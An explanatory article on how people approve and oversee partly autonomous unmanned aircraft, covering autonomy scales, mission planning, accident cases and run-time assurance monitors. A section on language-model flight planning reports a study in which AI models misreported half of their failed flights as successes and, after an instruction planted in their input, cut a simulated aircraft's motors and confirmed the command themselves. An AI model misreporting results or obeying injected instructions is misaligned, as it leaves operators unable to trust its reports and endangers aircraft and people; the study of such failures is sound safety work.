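# Human approval and oversight in partly autonomous unmanned aircraft

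## Unmanned aircraft and the middle levels of autonomy

An unmanned aircraft flies without a pilot on board. People steer some of these aircraft by hand over a radio link. Many others follow a mission plan and adjust their flight on the way. The plan contains the route, tasks, limits and contingency responses that people load before take-off. At the middle levels of autonomy, the aircraft plans and executes tasks within a mission that people have set, while an operator supervises from a control station or another aircraft and approves some of its decisions. At an approval gate, the aircraft may not carry out a decision until the operator has answered or has had a set time to object.

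Designers of partly autonomous unmanned aircraft choose a level of approval between two extremes. If operators had to approve every rudder movement, they would in effect be flying the aircraft, but with a delay, and if they had nothing to approve, they would have to notice problems without being prompted. Approval at a level in between is useful only if the operator can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

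The word "autonomy" suggests more independence than these machines have. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, defined it in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing". The Board added that people supervise every autonomous system at some level. In 2011 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation standards, defined an autonomous aircraft as one that does not allow a pilot to intervene in the management of the flight. The US National Research Council, in *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), thought this definition unfortunate because hardly anyone would design such an aircraft, and proposed replacing "does not allow" with "does not require".

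### The parts of the system

An unmanned aircraft system includes the aircraft, a control station and the data link between them. The station may be on the ground, on a ship or in another aircraft. On a reconnaissance flight, the payload is mostly cameras and other sensors. The onboard autopilot holds the aircraft's attitude, height and course. The mission planner is the software people use to build the mission plan, and they or the aircraft later use it to revise the plan.

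Olson and Wuennenberg, in *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, use a model from the engineer Thomas Sheridan to trace the path of a command. The operator enters a goal (a waypoint, speed or altitude) at a computer with displays and input devices. That computer passes the goal to a lower-level computer, which turns it into commands for the actuators that move the control surfaces. Sheridan calls this arrangement, in which the operator supplies goals and then watches whether the aircraft meets them, supervisory control.

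Autopilots are much older than this arrangement. Sperry developed one in 1912, and at a 1914 show in Paris an aircraft flew past steadily under its control while both pilots stood on the wings. The larger change for unmanned aircraft came in the early 1990s. According to the National Research Council, waypoint navigation then let them fly complicated paths without a pilot's continuous input, and satellite links let operators sit far away. The delay on those links ruled out flying by hand in real time, but automatic take-off and landing removed the need for it when timing mattered most. In 1998, designers built the first ground station for Global Hawk, a large US reconnaissance aircraft, without a stick or rudder pedals.

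### Three loops, one inside another

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, divide the control of an unmanned aircraft into three nested loops. The innermost loop, guidance and motion, keeps the aircraft in the air and pointing the right way. The middle loop, navigation, takes the aircraft to its waypoints on time and keeps it out of threat areas and no-fly zones. The outermost loop manages the mission and the payload, which requires a person or an automated system to examine what the sensors pick up and decide how to respond. Monitoring the health of the aircraft's systems is a separate task that runs alongside all three.

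The nesting matters because a failure in an inner loop disrupts the loops outside it. An aircraft that cannot hold itself level cannot reach a waypoint, and if it cannot reach the waypoint, it cannot photograph anything there. Human attention follows a similar order, since flying by hand takes up most of it and leaves only the remainder for navigation and sensors. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that one person can control several aircraft only if the innermost loop is fully automatic.

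Designers can and do automate each loop to a different degree. Predator, a US surveillance aircraft that later carried weapons, had a remote operator with stick and rudder, whereas Global Hawk offered only limited manual control. The degree of automation can also vary within a single loop. Olson and Wuennenberg give the example of an aircraft that reports its position automatically but leaves collision avoidance to the operator, because nobody trusts its intruder alarms enough.

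### Ten steps and four functions

The best-known scale for describing such arrangements comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles, their manipulators and their sensors. The ten steps below follow the version reprinted by Cummings and Mitchell. The three that matter most for approval are quoted, and the rest are paraphrased.

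| Step | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help; the human takes every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | "suggests one alternative" |
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves" |
| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" |
| 7 | Acts, and must then inform the human |
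| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

The scale measures different things at different steps. Steps 2 to 4 concern how many options the human sees, steps 5 and 6 concern who makes the final decision, and steps 7 to 9 concern what the human learns afterwards. An aircraft could easily score high on one of these and low on another.

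Sheridan helped to revise the scheme. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out to give designers a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They distinguished four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In collision avoidance, a sensor tracks the other aircraft, software estimates how close it will come, a person or the software chooses a manoeuvre, and the autopilot flies it. A designer might fully automate the first two functions and the last, but require human approval for the third.

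The approval step usually comes late in the process, after the machine has gathered and filtered the information and drawn up a proposal. The operator judges that proposal largely from information the same machine supplied, so if a sensor misses a second intruder, the operator will probably miss it too.

### Consent and exception

Step 5 corresponds to management by consent, in which the machine proposes an action and takes it only after a person approves. Step 6 corresponds to management by exception, in which the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action, usually within a set time. Both terms belong to a longer list by the aviation researcher Charles Billings, which Olson and Wuennenberg apply to unmanned aircraft. The list runs from direct manual control to operation in which the human may be unable to intervene. Management by delegation, in which the operator gives specific instructions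 and the automation follows them for as long as it can, is just below management by consent.

Collision avoidance again shows how the levels differ. Under delegation, the operator hands the task over in advance, so the display has to show who currently has it and warn when the automation can no longer cope. Under consent, the aircraft proposes an avoidance manoeuvre and flies it only if the operator approves. The operator needs enough information and time to judge the manoeuvre, and Olson and Wuennenberg warn that time pressure can make informed consent hard to give. Under exception, the aircraft turns without waiting for approval, and the operator may step in afterwards. This may demand more of the operator, who has to recognise what the aircraft is doing and why before deciding whether to stop it.

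Billings's version of management by exception differs slightly from step 6, where the time to veto comes before the action. Both allow the aircraft to act if the operator doesn't reply, while management by consent requires the operator's approval first. If the data link fails just after a request goes out, an aircraft working by consent keeps waiting and one working by exception goes ahead, unless the mission plan provides otherwise.

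### ALFUS and its three axes

Neither the ten steps nor Billings's list accounts for how hard the job is. A working group under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tried to add this. The group began in 2003 and drew on government laboratories, the armed services and contractors. After 17 workshops, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) published the first version of its framework in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*. ALFUS covers unmanned vehicles of every kind, on land, at sea and in the air.

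The group's standard example is a washing machine. It runs a whole cycle without human help, yet nobody would credit it with much autonomy, since the task is simple and the inside of the drum holds few surprises. ALFUS therefore describes a machine on three axes:

- Mission complexity covers such matters as how many subtasks a mission contains, how much the machine must replan on the way and how far it must work with others.
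- Environmental complexity rises as the surroundings become more changeable and harder to perceive, and as fewer of the machine's possible moves are correct ones.
- Human independence describes how much the machine does without a person, on several measures that include the share of mission time a person spends interacting with it.

To score a machine, an evaluator breaks its mission into subtasks, rates each of the smallest subtasks on the metrics for each axis, and uses weighted averages to combine the ratings up to the level of the whole mission. In the document's example, a route reconnaissance includes the subtask of moving to a standoff position. This subtask scores 6 on one complexity metric and 8 on another, with weights of 1 and 1.2, so its combined score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. That score is more precise than the method could support at the time, because elsewhere Huang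 and colleagues restrict the weights to zero and one until guidelines exist, and list the scales for several metrics as still to be defined.

The summary table runs from 0 to 10 on each axis, but it describes human independence at only five of those numbers. At 0 the machine is under remote control. At 1 the human decides and provides waypoints. At 4 the human "approves decisions" and provides tactical goals, interacting with the machine 36 to 65 per cent of the time. At 7 the machine informs people, who provide strategic goals, and at 10 it performs on its own with almost no human interaction. Each programme defines its own levels from these summaries, so ALFUS does not set a fixed band of levels at which approval applies.

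The level numbers also differ in meaning from one scale to another. Level 4 in ALFUS corresponds to human approval, but on Sheridan and Verplank's scale the computer only makes a suggestion at level 4, and human approval comes at level 5.

ALFUS is more useful here for its verbal description of a middle level of autonomy. A machine at this level "plans and executes tasks to complete an operator specified mission". It has a limited understanding of changes in its surroundings and a limited ability to respond to them, and it relies on the operator for about half the input. The one-half figure is imprecise, but the rest of the description fits most aircraft that use approval gates.

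### The quarrel over levels

Much of the criticism of level scales concerns what a single number leaves out. Huang and colleagues illustrate this themselves with three imagined designs, whose scores for mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence are (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6). The second does a simple job almost unaided, and the third does a complicated one in easy surroundings. Each design's scores add up to 15, so a buyer who knew only the total could not tell them apart. The working group agreed that a single index oversimplifies.

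The same loss occurs within the axis of human independence. Cummings and Mitchell criticize two earlier experiments, in which people supervised up to four simulated aircraft, for assigning one level of automation without distinguishing the control loops. If performance improves under "management by consent", it is unclear whether automating navigation or sensors produced the benefit. In their own experiment, they kept the level of automation constant in the two inner loops and varied it only in the outermost.

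The Defense Science Board went further and recommended that the US defence department abandon levels of autonomy. It had reviewed many studies that the department had funded and judged them counter-productive because they drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. They also implied that a vehicle works at one level for a whole mission, when it can work at several levels at once, with a person closely involved in some functions and absent from others.

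The Board most strongly criticised the use of the scale as a development plan. Programmes had treated Sheridan's levels as milestones, although he had meant them to describe the state of interaction at a given moment. A team trying to reach the next level builds the functions listed for it, and may neglect the displays that show an operator whether the aircraft is still doing what the mission needs. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that readers had taken the level descriptions surprisingly seriously.

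The Board proposed examining three aspects of a design instead of using levels: which functions go to the computer and which to people at each rank, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander; how that division changes over the course of a mission; and what is lost elsewhere in the system for each gain. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing for industry by the head of the department's autonomy research group, adopted both the Board's definition of autonomy and this framework.

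The complaint came up again at a workshop that the National Academies recorded in *Human-Automation Interaction Considerations for Unmanned Aerial System Integration* (2018), where a participant objected to putting automation on a "single-line spectrum", as if designers only moved a slider back and forth. In an exchange with the human factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models of levels and types of automation may also fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that the models' predictions don't match real-life observations.

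The argument for keeping levels is that they are useful in procurement. Huang and colleagues report that by 2007 the military users of unmanned systems had struggled for years to find a common way to state their requirements. They needed shared definitions so that different organisations could compare systems, and a short way to explain to decision-makers how much autonomy a system required, with a more detailed version for developers and testers. A level can also serve as a minimum requirement in a contract. The US Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which worked with the ALFUS group, settled on five levels: remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous.

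Researchers also need a vocabulary for the middle levels in particular. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an older practice in which designers gave each task either to the human or to the machine. Researchers turned to intermediate levels to keep operators involved, hoping that operators who still had a part in the task would know better what was going on and cope better when the automation failed. To test this, researchers must be able to specify which intermediate arrangement an experiment used.

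These positions conflict less than the Board's language suggests. ALFUS already treats a level as a nominal figure that may change during a mission, and it allows evaluators to score a single task as well as a whole vehicle. The Board's objection applies most strongly when someone assigns one level to an aircraft and then bases design or purchasing decisions on it. For human approval, "level 5" is much more informative as a description of one decision in one phase of a flight than as a description of an aircraft.

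### One flight

After a flood, a small aircraft might be sent to photograph four bridges along a river. Before take-off, the operator draws a corridor two kilometres wide and sets the order of the bridges and the fuel that must remain at landing. The operator also programs the aircraft to climb, wait ten minutes and fly home if it loses its data connection, which is called lost link. Finally, the operator sets the delegated limits, which define the changes the aircraft may make without the operator's approval. In this case, it may change its track within the corridor and repeat a pass once if the pictures are poor.

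In the air, the autopilot works at step 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale: it corrects for gusts many times a second and reports the corrections only if someone calls up the display. Near the second bridge, heavy rain on the route leads the navigation software to shift the track by 600 metres, still inside the corridor, and notify the operator afterwards, which is step 7. The pictures of the third bridge come out blurred, so the aircraft flies that pass again, also at step 7.

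Then the camera picks up what may be people on a roof, three kilometres outside the corridor. Flying there would exceed the aircraft's delegated limits, so it sends the operator the picture, a proposed detour and the fuel it would need. For the minute it waits, it continues towards the fourth bridge, with the mission loop at step 5 and the autopilot still at step 8. The operator studies the picture and approves the detour.

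The detour takes longer than planned because of the wind, and visiting the fourth bridge would now cut into the landing reserve. The aircraft proposes to skip the bridge and gives the operator sixty seconds to object, which is step 6. The operator does not object, so the aircraft turns for home.

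## What people decide before take-off

On the flood flight, the operator dealt with two requests while the aircraft was in the air. Nearly everything else the aircraft did followed from choices made on the ground about the corridor, the order of the bridges, the landing reserve and the response to lost link. Larger aircraft can depend on such choices even more. On Global Hawk, people program the whole flight in advance, including take-off and landing, and the crew mostly monitors the aircraft and controls its sensors, according to *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, Williams's 2004 review for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

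### Writing the plan

Planners start with the objective, which for the flood flight is a set of usable pictures of four bridges. They turn it into tasks, each with a place and sometimes a deadline. If engineers need the pictures before the river peaks at three o'clock, that deadline determines the latest take-off time. The planners then draw the route as a series of waypoints, each with a position, an altitude and a speed, and work out the timing from the distances and the forecast wind. They often have to revise the route to suit the sensor tasks, because a camera needs a certain height, angle and speed to take a sharp picture.

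People then set the boundaries, such as the corridor, the minimum height above the ground and the areas the aircraft may not enter. These have to cover the emergency routes as well as the main one, because a straight line home from the third bridge may cross an airfield that the main route avoids.

The fuel needed also depends on the emergency responses. If the flood aircraft loses its link, it waits ten minutes and then flies home, so at every waypoint it needs enough fuel for the wait, the flight home and the landing reserve. Suppose it is expected to reach the fourth bridge with 60 minutes of fuel, the flight home takes 25 minutes in the forecast wind, and the landing reserve is 20 minutes. It needs 10 + 25 + 20 = 55 minutes of fuel at that point, so the plan leaves five minutes to spare (ignoring the climb).

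Engine trouble needs a different response. The aircraft may be unable to reach home, so planners have to find landing sites within gliding distance along the route. In 2007, NASA flew a Predator B, a larger version of the Predator, over US wildfires on eight flights of up to 20 hours. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NASA's planners selected more than 280 primary and secondary emergency landing sites, based on how far the aircraft could glide from about 23,000 feet. For bad weather, the plan might be for the aircraft to hold, turn back or use another airfield. Planners have to define "bad" in terms of conditions the aircraft can measure or the operator can report.

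A Global Hawk crashed off Spain in June 2018 partly because its mission plan included too few places to land. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Oil Leak, Improper Mission Planning Caused 2018 RQ-4 Crash* reports the Air Force's findings. An oil line cracked, and the engine stopped about 12 hours into the flight. Three airfields in Portugal were closer than the naval station at Rota in Spain, but the plan had no waypoints for them because they had been left off the list of available airfields for administrative reasons. Global Hawk pilots are not trained to land the aircraft manually. The pilot glided towards Rota for almost an hour and then ditched in the sea, which cost $98.83 million. A person supervised the aircraft throughout but could choose only among destinations that planners had coded weeks earlier.

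Even the commands that take a Global Hawk off its route rely on the plan. According to *Global Hawk Operational Overview*, a briefing by Molinari, one of the aircraft's pilots, the return-to-base command starts a route that the planners have already stored, and the land command looks up the start of the approach in the plan. Molinari warns that the commands to hold, to go to a waypoint and to land do not guarantee terrain avoidance. After a go-to-waypoint command, the guarantee returns only when the aircraft has passed the chosen waypoint and is following the plan again.

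### Checking, approving and loading

Software can make the first checks by comparing each leg of the route with the boundaries, the terrain and the fuel rule, and flagging any violation. But it can only find violations of limits that somebody has entered. For example, if the only speed limit is the aircraft's maximum flying speed, the software will accept a plan to taxi at cruising speed.

Planners can simulate the plan on a computer model of the aircraft. Simulation can reveal faults that no single value shows, such as a turn too tight for the aircraft's speed on arrival, but it tests only the branches and weather that the planners choose to run. A second person, preferably one who did not write the plan, can check whether it serves the objective. If a planner has marked the wrong bridge, the route to it may still satisfy every constraint, and the simulated flight may show no faults.

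Whoever has authority over the flight then approves the plan, and the control station loads it into the aircraft. The aircraft can confirm that it received every item, which guards against missing waypoints but not against errors in the approved plan.

For a large aircraft, this work can take months. Williams quotes the timetable from an Air Force accident report of February 2000. Negotiations over a Global Hawk mission, its targets and its routes began up to 270 days before the flight, and the mission planners joined at 90 days. Once the targets were final, writing and validating the plan took three to five weeks. Validation, including any corrections, was scheduled to start 18 days before take-off and last ten days.

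### Approval given in advance

Each stored response specifies an action for the aircraft to take if a particular condition arises. The person who approves the plan approves that action in advance, and the aircraft carries it out later, when the condition appears to hold. Approving actions in advance gives planners time to study maps and consult colleagues, which an operator with sixty seconds to answer does not have. For lost link there is no alternative, because the aircraft cannot contact an operator.

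The weakness of deciding before take-off is that the decisions rest on a forecast, which may be wrong. Suppose the wind at the fourth bridge is stronger than forecast and the flight home takes 35 minutes instead of 25. If the link fails there, the aircraft follows its plan exactly. It waits ten minutes, flies home and lands with 15 minutes of fuel, which is less than the reserve the operator set. An operator who knew about the wind would probably have cancelled the wait.

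The aircraft can also detect the condition incorrectly. Williams describes the crash in November 2000 of an early Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that the US Navy was developing. Ground handling had damaged its antennas, and its radar altimeter read 2 feet while the helicopter hovered at 500 feet. When the crew gave the command to land, it descended 2 feet, registered a landing and shut down its engine, as designed. A reviewer would have had no reason to object to this rule, since shutting down the engine after landing is sensible.

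A false signal from outside can have the same effect. In March 1999 staff at Nellis Air Force Base destroyed a Global Hawk by testing a flight termination code, unaware that the aircraft was flying within range. Drezner and Leonard (2002) note in *Innovative Development*, a history of the flight tests written for the research organisation RAND, that the aircraft responded as its designers intended and that no one, on board or on the ground, was in a position to disregard the command. The aircraft and its payload had cost about $45 million.

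### Eighty stored branches

Even a careful reader may miss errors in a plan before take-off. A small plan with 20 waypoints and four contingencies at each (lost link, engine trouble, bad weather and low fuel) has 80 stored branches in addition to the main route. Reading the branches at two minutes each takes two hours and forty minutes. If the reader makes a mistake on one branch in a hundred, the chance of checking all 80 without a mistake is about 45 per cent (0.99^80).

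More time would not solve the problem, because the fault may not be visible in the written instructions. In one branch, the aircraft might have to turn left, climb to 900 metres and fly to waypoint 3. Each instruction is permissible, but whether the branch is safe depends on the aircraft's speed when it turns, its remaining fuel and whether there is a ridge in the way. The reader would have to work all of this out for each branch.

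Contingencies can also follow one another. If any of the other three can arise while the aircraft is flying a branch, the 80 branches lead to 240 further cases. A computer can simulate large numbers of such cases. Testing the original 80 branches under each combination of three wind strengths and three fuel states, for example, takes 720 simulated flights. It is better for people to check the objective, the limits and the rules for each contingency, and to look for cases that nobody has simulated. Global Hawk's plans were much larger than this example. Drezner and Leonard mention missions with hundreds of waypoints, which the Air Force's planning system was not designed to handle.

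### The Global Hawk taxi accident

On 6 December 1999, a Global Hawk left the runway at Edwards Air Force Base in California because of an error in one such branch. According to Drezner and Leonard, the aircraft received a command to return early after a temperature problem in the avionics bay, which houses its electronics. Because of heavy air traffic at Edwards, it had to use a secondary contingency plan for landing and taxiing. Nobody had validated the taxi commands in that plan.

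The aircraft landed well and came to a full stop, but then suddenly accelerated, Liang (2000) reported in *Air Force* when the accident board's findings came out. According to Williams, the crew had commanded it to begin taxiing, unaware that the plan contained a taxi speed of 155 knots (about 290 km/h) at that waypoint. A bug in the planning software had inserted that speed. The aircraft could not make the turn, ran off the runway and collapsed its nose gear.

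Williams writes that the aircraft landed at an alternate airport, whereas Drezner and Leonard, Liang and Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* place the accident at Edwards. Liang and Williams emphasise the software fault, while Drezner and Leonard emphasise the failure of mission planning. These explanations are compatible, since the software produced the wrong number and validation failed to catch it.

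Drezner and Leonard also explain why validation was weak. The contractors knew when they bid that a planning system fit for sustained operations would cost much more, and the programme deliberately put off that spending. Flight test staff were working on five or more mission plans at once. The Air Force squadron that helped with the planning said afterwards that it had expected a breakdown. Flight testing stopped for about three months, and the programme changed its validation procedures.

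Just before the accident, the crew told the aircraft to taxi, which triggered a stored speed they did not know about. Williams recommends that anyone who gives a taxi command have information about the intended speed. One line on a display showing that speed might have prevented this accident, even with the error still in the plan.

### The Fire Scout flight towards Washington

In the second case, the stored response was sound, but the aircraft failed to carry it out. On 2 August 2010 the Navy was testing a later version of Fire Scout at Patuxent River in Maryland. The helicopter was supposed to fly a preprogrammed route over nearby Webster Field, according to a Navy spokesman in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. About 75 minutes after take-off, the operators lost the link. The stored response was to return to the airfield and land, according to the Navy commander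 quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*.

Instead, the helicopter flew about 23 miles (37 km) north-north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News put it about 40 miles from the city. The operators moved to another control station, restored the link and landed the helicopter at Webster Field. The Navy told FlightGlobal (2010) that a software anomaly had let the aircraft deviate from its preprogrammed procedures. The Navy restricted Fire Scout operations and developed a software fix.

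*ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (The Register, 2010) gives the most likely trigger, based on Navy statements to the trade press. A command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, and the helicopter abandoned the routine. If so, reading the lost-link response before take-off would not have revealed the fault. A test could have revealed it only by sending a command at almost exactly that moment, and the Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006.

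The handover between people and the stored plan caused another problem in August 2021, when a Global Hawk crashed near Grand Forks, North Dakota. A workstation in its control station had locked up, so the aircraft had to return on a preprogrammed route, which still required the pilot to cut the ground communications link before the aircraft reached the start of its approach. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED* attributes the aircraft's failure to descend as planned to the pilot not cutting the link in time.

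### Plans drafted by language models

Writing a plan takes skill and time, so several research groups have tried using language models to draft plans from a person's description of the mission in ordinary language. Their systems differ in how much of the planning the model does and what the person has to do.

Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, give the model a narrow job. A pilot types an instruction in a chat window, for example to deliver supplies to a supermarket. The model extracts the kinds of place to visit and the pilot's constraints, and a map service supplies the locations. Conventional algorithms then do the planning in three steps:

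- The route planner puts the places in order, weighing mission completion, flight quality and cost.
- The path planner adds waypoints between each pair of places and keeps them out of restricted airspace.
- The control platform adds the take-off, holding and landing patterns for each place.

The pilot can inspect and change the output after each step, and a safety pilot monitors the flight. This lets them intervene, but it is weaker than an approval gate if nothing requires the pilot to examine the plan. Yuan and colleagues report a success rate above 97 per cent for medium- and long-range missions between 2,000 pairs of US airports, which they treat as a measure of planning, not of completed flights. Each instruction was translated into a trajectory in under three seconds, though this speed does not make the trajectory quicker to check.

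*Chat with UAV* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of the work to models. One model turns the user's request into a plan, using a library of predefined behaviours, and a second selects and runs the commands. This split is meant to prevent the mixing of code into plans that can happen when one model does both jobs. On their own set of 80 tasks, 20 in each of four categories, Wang and colleagues report that using two models raised the success rate by 30 per cent over a single-model system. The user mainly contributes the request, and predefined libraries limit what the models can do with it.

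*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) reports the most detailed safety results. Its software, DroneServer, lets a language model command an aircraft step by step or hand over a complete flight plan. DroneServer treats the model as untrusted, so it checks every command against limits on altitude, speed and position, and every uploaded plan against a geofence, a boundary that the aircraft may not cross. In 110 simulated trials that called for a flight outside the geofence, the models declined 48 times and DroneServer blocked the other 62 attempts.

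DroneServer also requires confirmation of dangerous commands such as cutting the motors, but the model gives it, and no person sees the request. The server describes the consequences and sends a one-time code, which the model must return. A confirmation step gives little protection if whoever made the mistake also confirms the command. Ramos Silva and Burke tested DroneServer's step by planting an instruction to cut the motors in the text that the model received. Models that followed the instruction also returned the code, and the simulated aircraft's motors stopped.

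Ramos Silva and Burke judged success from flight records. In simulation, eight of eleven models passed at least 90 per cent of six routine missions on ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot. When the score included how long the aircraft held its position in the first mission, only one model reached 90 per cent. The models had no clock, and when told to hold for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds in 26 of 110 trials.

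The models reported 62 of 124 failed flights as successes, so an operator who relied on their summaries would have missed half of the failures. In 23 of those 62 flights, the server had sent a true message that was easy to misread, most often "success" when the autopilot had accepted a movement command but the aircraft had not yet moved. In five others, the server had wrongly reported the mission complete.

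Long missions went better when the plan was stored outside the model. A simple script with no language model gave the server a complete plan, and the simulated aircraft flew it for 37.8 minutes, including four minutes with the script disconnected. Three of nine long missions passed when a language model was supervising.

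## What the aircraft decides in flight

A stored plan covers only the conditions people expected, so software on the aircraft has to respond to what happens in flight. The software repeatedly measures the aircraft's state and surroundings and compares them with the plan. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, it chooses a response and checks whether that response is within the delegated limits. If it is, the aircraft carries it out and reports it. Otherwise, the aircraft sends the operator a request for approval.

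### One turn of the cycle

On the flood flight, the navigation software estimates position, speed and remaining fuel from satellite signals, motion sensors and a fuel gauge. Near the second bridge, it compares the next leg of the route with the latest rain map and finds that the leg runs through heavy rain, which the plan forbids. The software detects this conflict while the aircraft is still in clear air because it projects the flight forward.

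Suppose the software finds three ways to avoid the rain: pass it 600 metres to the left, pass it 1,200 metres to the right, or circle until it moves on. The corridor extends only 1,000 metres to each side of the centre line, which rules out the right-hand track. Circling stays inside the corridor but uses fuel for an unknown time. Moving left over three kilometres and back over the next three adds about 120 metres (2 × (√(3,000² + 600²) − 3,000)), or six seconds at 20 metres per second. The software therefore steers the aircraft left and notifies the operator.

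A vehicle can check its progress against the plan using time alone. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of an underwater vehicle that has to visit a series of points. After each point, the fully autonomous version compares the time taken with the time expected, and if it is late, it replans the route, reschedules its tasks or changes their priority. The semi-autonomous version plans its own path between points and avoids collisions, but the operator decides how to rearrange the visits to make up lost time.

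Limits on delegated decisions have to apply to the predicted outcome of a response as well as its first move, because a turn that is harmless now may cause the aircraft to use up its landing reserve twenty minutes later. They also have to cap the total fuel used by all changes. If the flood aircraft could make any change that used less than a minute of fuel, ten permitted changes could together use nearly ten minutes, when the plan leaves only five to spare at the fourth bridge. Letting the aircraft repeat a pass only once avoids this problem.

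The test also depends on the accuracy of the aircraft's measurements. If the fuel gauge reads too high, a detour that cuts into the fuel reserve will pass the test, and the operator will receive an ordinary notification.

In *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper for the standards body ASTM International, Blanks, Cook and colleagues distinguish authority (the power to decide), responsibility (the duty to carry out a task) and accountability (the obligation to answer for what was done). In their view, an operating company can delegate authority and responsibility to automation, but only a person or an organisation can be accountable. The company therefore needs some way to set the automation's behaviour and to see how it reaches its decisions.

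### Which decisions the aircraft takes alone

Several layers of software run this cycle at different speeds. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Layer | Example | Time available | Usual arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilot | Correct for a gust | Less than a second | Acts without asking |
| Collision avoidance | Climb away from another aircraft | Seconds | Acts without asking if the conflict is close |
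| Fault handling | Switch to a backup computer, or end the flight early | Less than a second to minutes | Switches to backups alone, often leaves the mission decision to people |
| Route replanning | Fly around rain | Tens of seconds to minutes | Acts within the delegated limits and asks beyond them |
| Task reallocation | Skip a bridge, or give it to another aircraft | Minutes | Usually asks |

The aircraft acts without asking its operator mainly because there is too little time to ask. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone flies at about 67 miles an hour (30 metres per second), according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). At that speed, it reaches an obstacle 150 metres ahead in five seconds. If the link takes half a second in each direction and the operator takes four seconds to look and press a key, the operator's answer reaches the drone just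 as it hits the obstacle.

An aircraft can handle some faults itself and leave others to its crew. *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (Defence Safety Authority, 2016) describes both arrangements on Watchkeeper, a British Army reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft has two flight computers, and a monitor selects between them without human approval. When both air temperature sensors failed on a flight in November 2015, the aircraft displayed a warning, and the crew consulted their reference cards and decided to continue. The choice of computer cannot wait, whereas the crew could take several minutes to decide whether the mission was still worth flying.

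Whether an action can be reversed also matters. An aircraft that sidesteps needlessly uses a little fuel and can return to its course, but shutting down an engine in the air may destroy the aircraft. Landing software still idles or stops engines without human approval, because doing so on the ground is harmless. The risk is therefore that the software has wrongly determined, in an earlier and apparently routine step, that the aircraft has landed.

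The layers can conflict. An avoidance manoeuvre may take the aircraft out of its corridor, which the route planner is not allowed to do on its own. Designers normally give the more urgent layer priority, and the route planner then has to find a way back.

### Run-time assurance

Software that replans routes or picks landing sites from camera images may be too complex for engineers to verify in every situation. With run-time assurance, they instead verify a small monitor and a simple fallback, such as braking to a hover, climbing or landing. The monitor switches control from the complex software to the fallback when the aircraft is about to cross a limit.

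ASTM International's standard F3269 describes this architecture. ASTM published it for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and extended it to aircraft in general in 2021. Its main parts are an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Engineers have to show that these parts are dependable enough for the risk of the flight, and can then accept weaker evidence about the complex function. The designer still has to choose the limits and margins for each aircraft.

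The monitor has to switch before the aircraft reaches the limit, because recovering takes space. For a multirotor flying straight at a geofence, the switching condition can be

d ≤ vτ + v²/(2a) + e

where d is the measured distance to the boundary, v is the speed towards it, τ is the delay before braking starts, a is the deceleration the aircraft can rely on, and e is the largest position error the designer allows for. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds, a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared and an allowance of 5 metres for error, the monitor has to switch 7.5 + 37.5 + 5 = 50 metres from the fence.

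The margin depends mostly on how pessimistic the designer is about the available deceleration, a. If a tailwind cuts a to 2 metres per second squared, the same aircraft needs about 69 metres. Always assuming the worst case restricts flight on small sites, since even the 50-metre margin leaves no room to fly towards the fence at that speed on a site 100 metres wide. A designer can instead lower the speed limit to 5 metres per second, which reduces the margin to only about 12 metres with the original figures. The monitor also needs a stricter condition for handing control back, or the aircraft may switch back and forth at the edge of the margin.

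These calculations do not protect against position errors larger than e. Suppose the navigation system places the multirotor 80 metres further inside the fence than it is. When the measured distance falls to 50 metres, the aircraft is already 30 metres outside, and it travels another 45 metres before stopping. An error in the other direction makes the monitor interrupt a safe flight. In simulation, the geofence check in DroneServer blocked every attempt that reached it, but a real monitor depends on the accuracy of the position its sensors supply.

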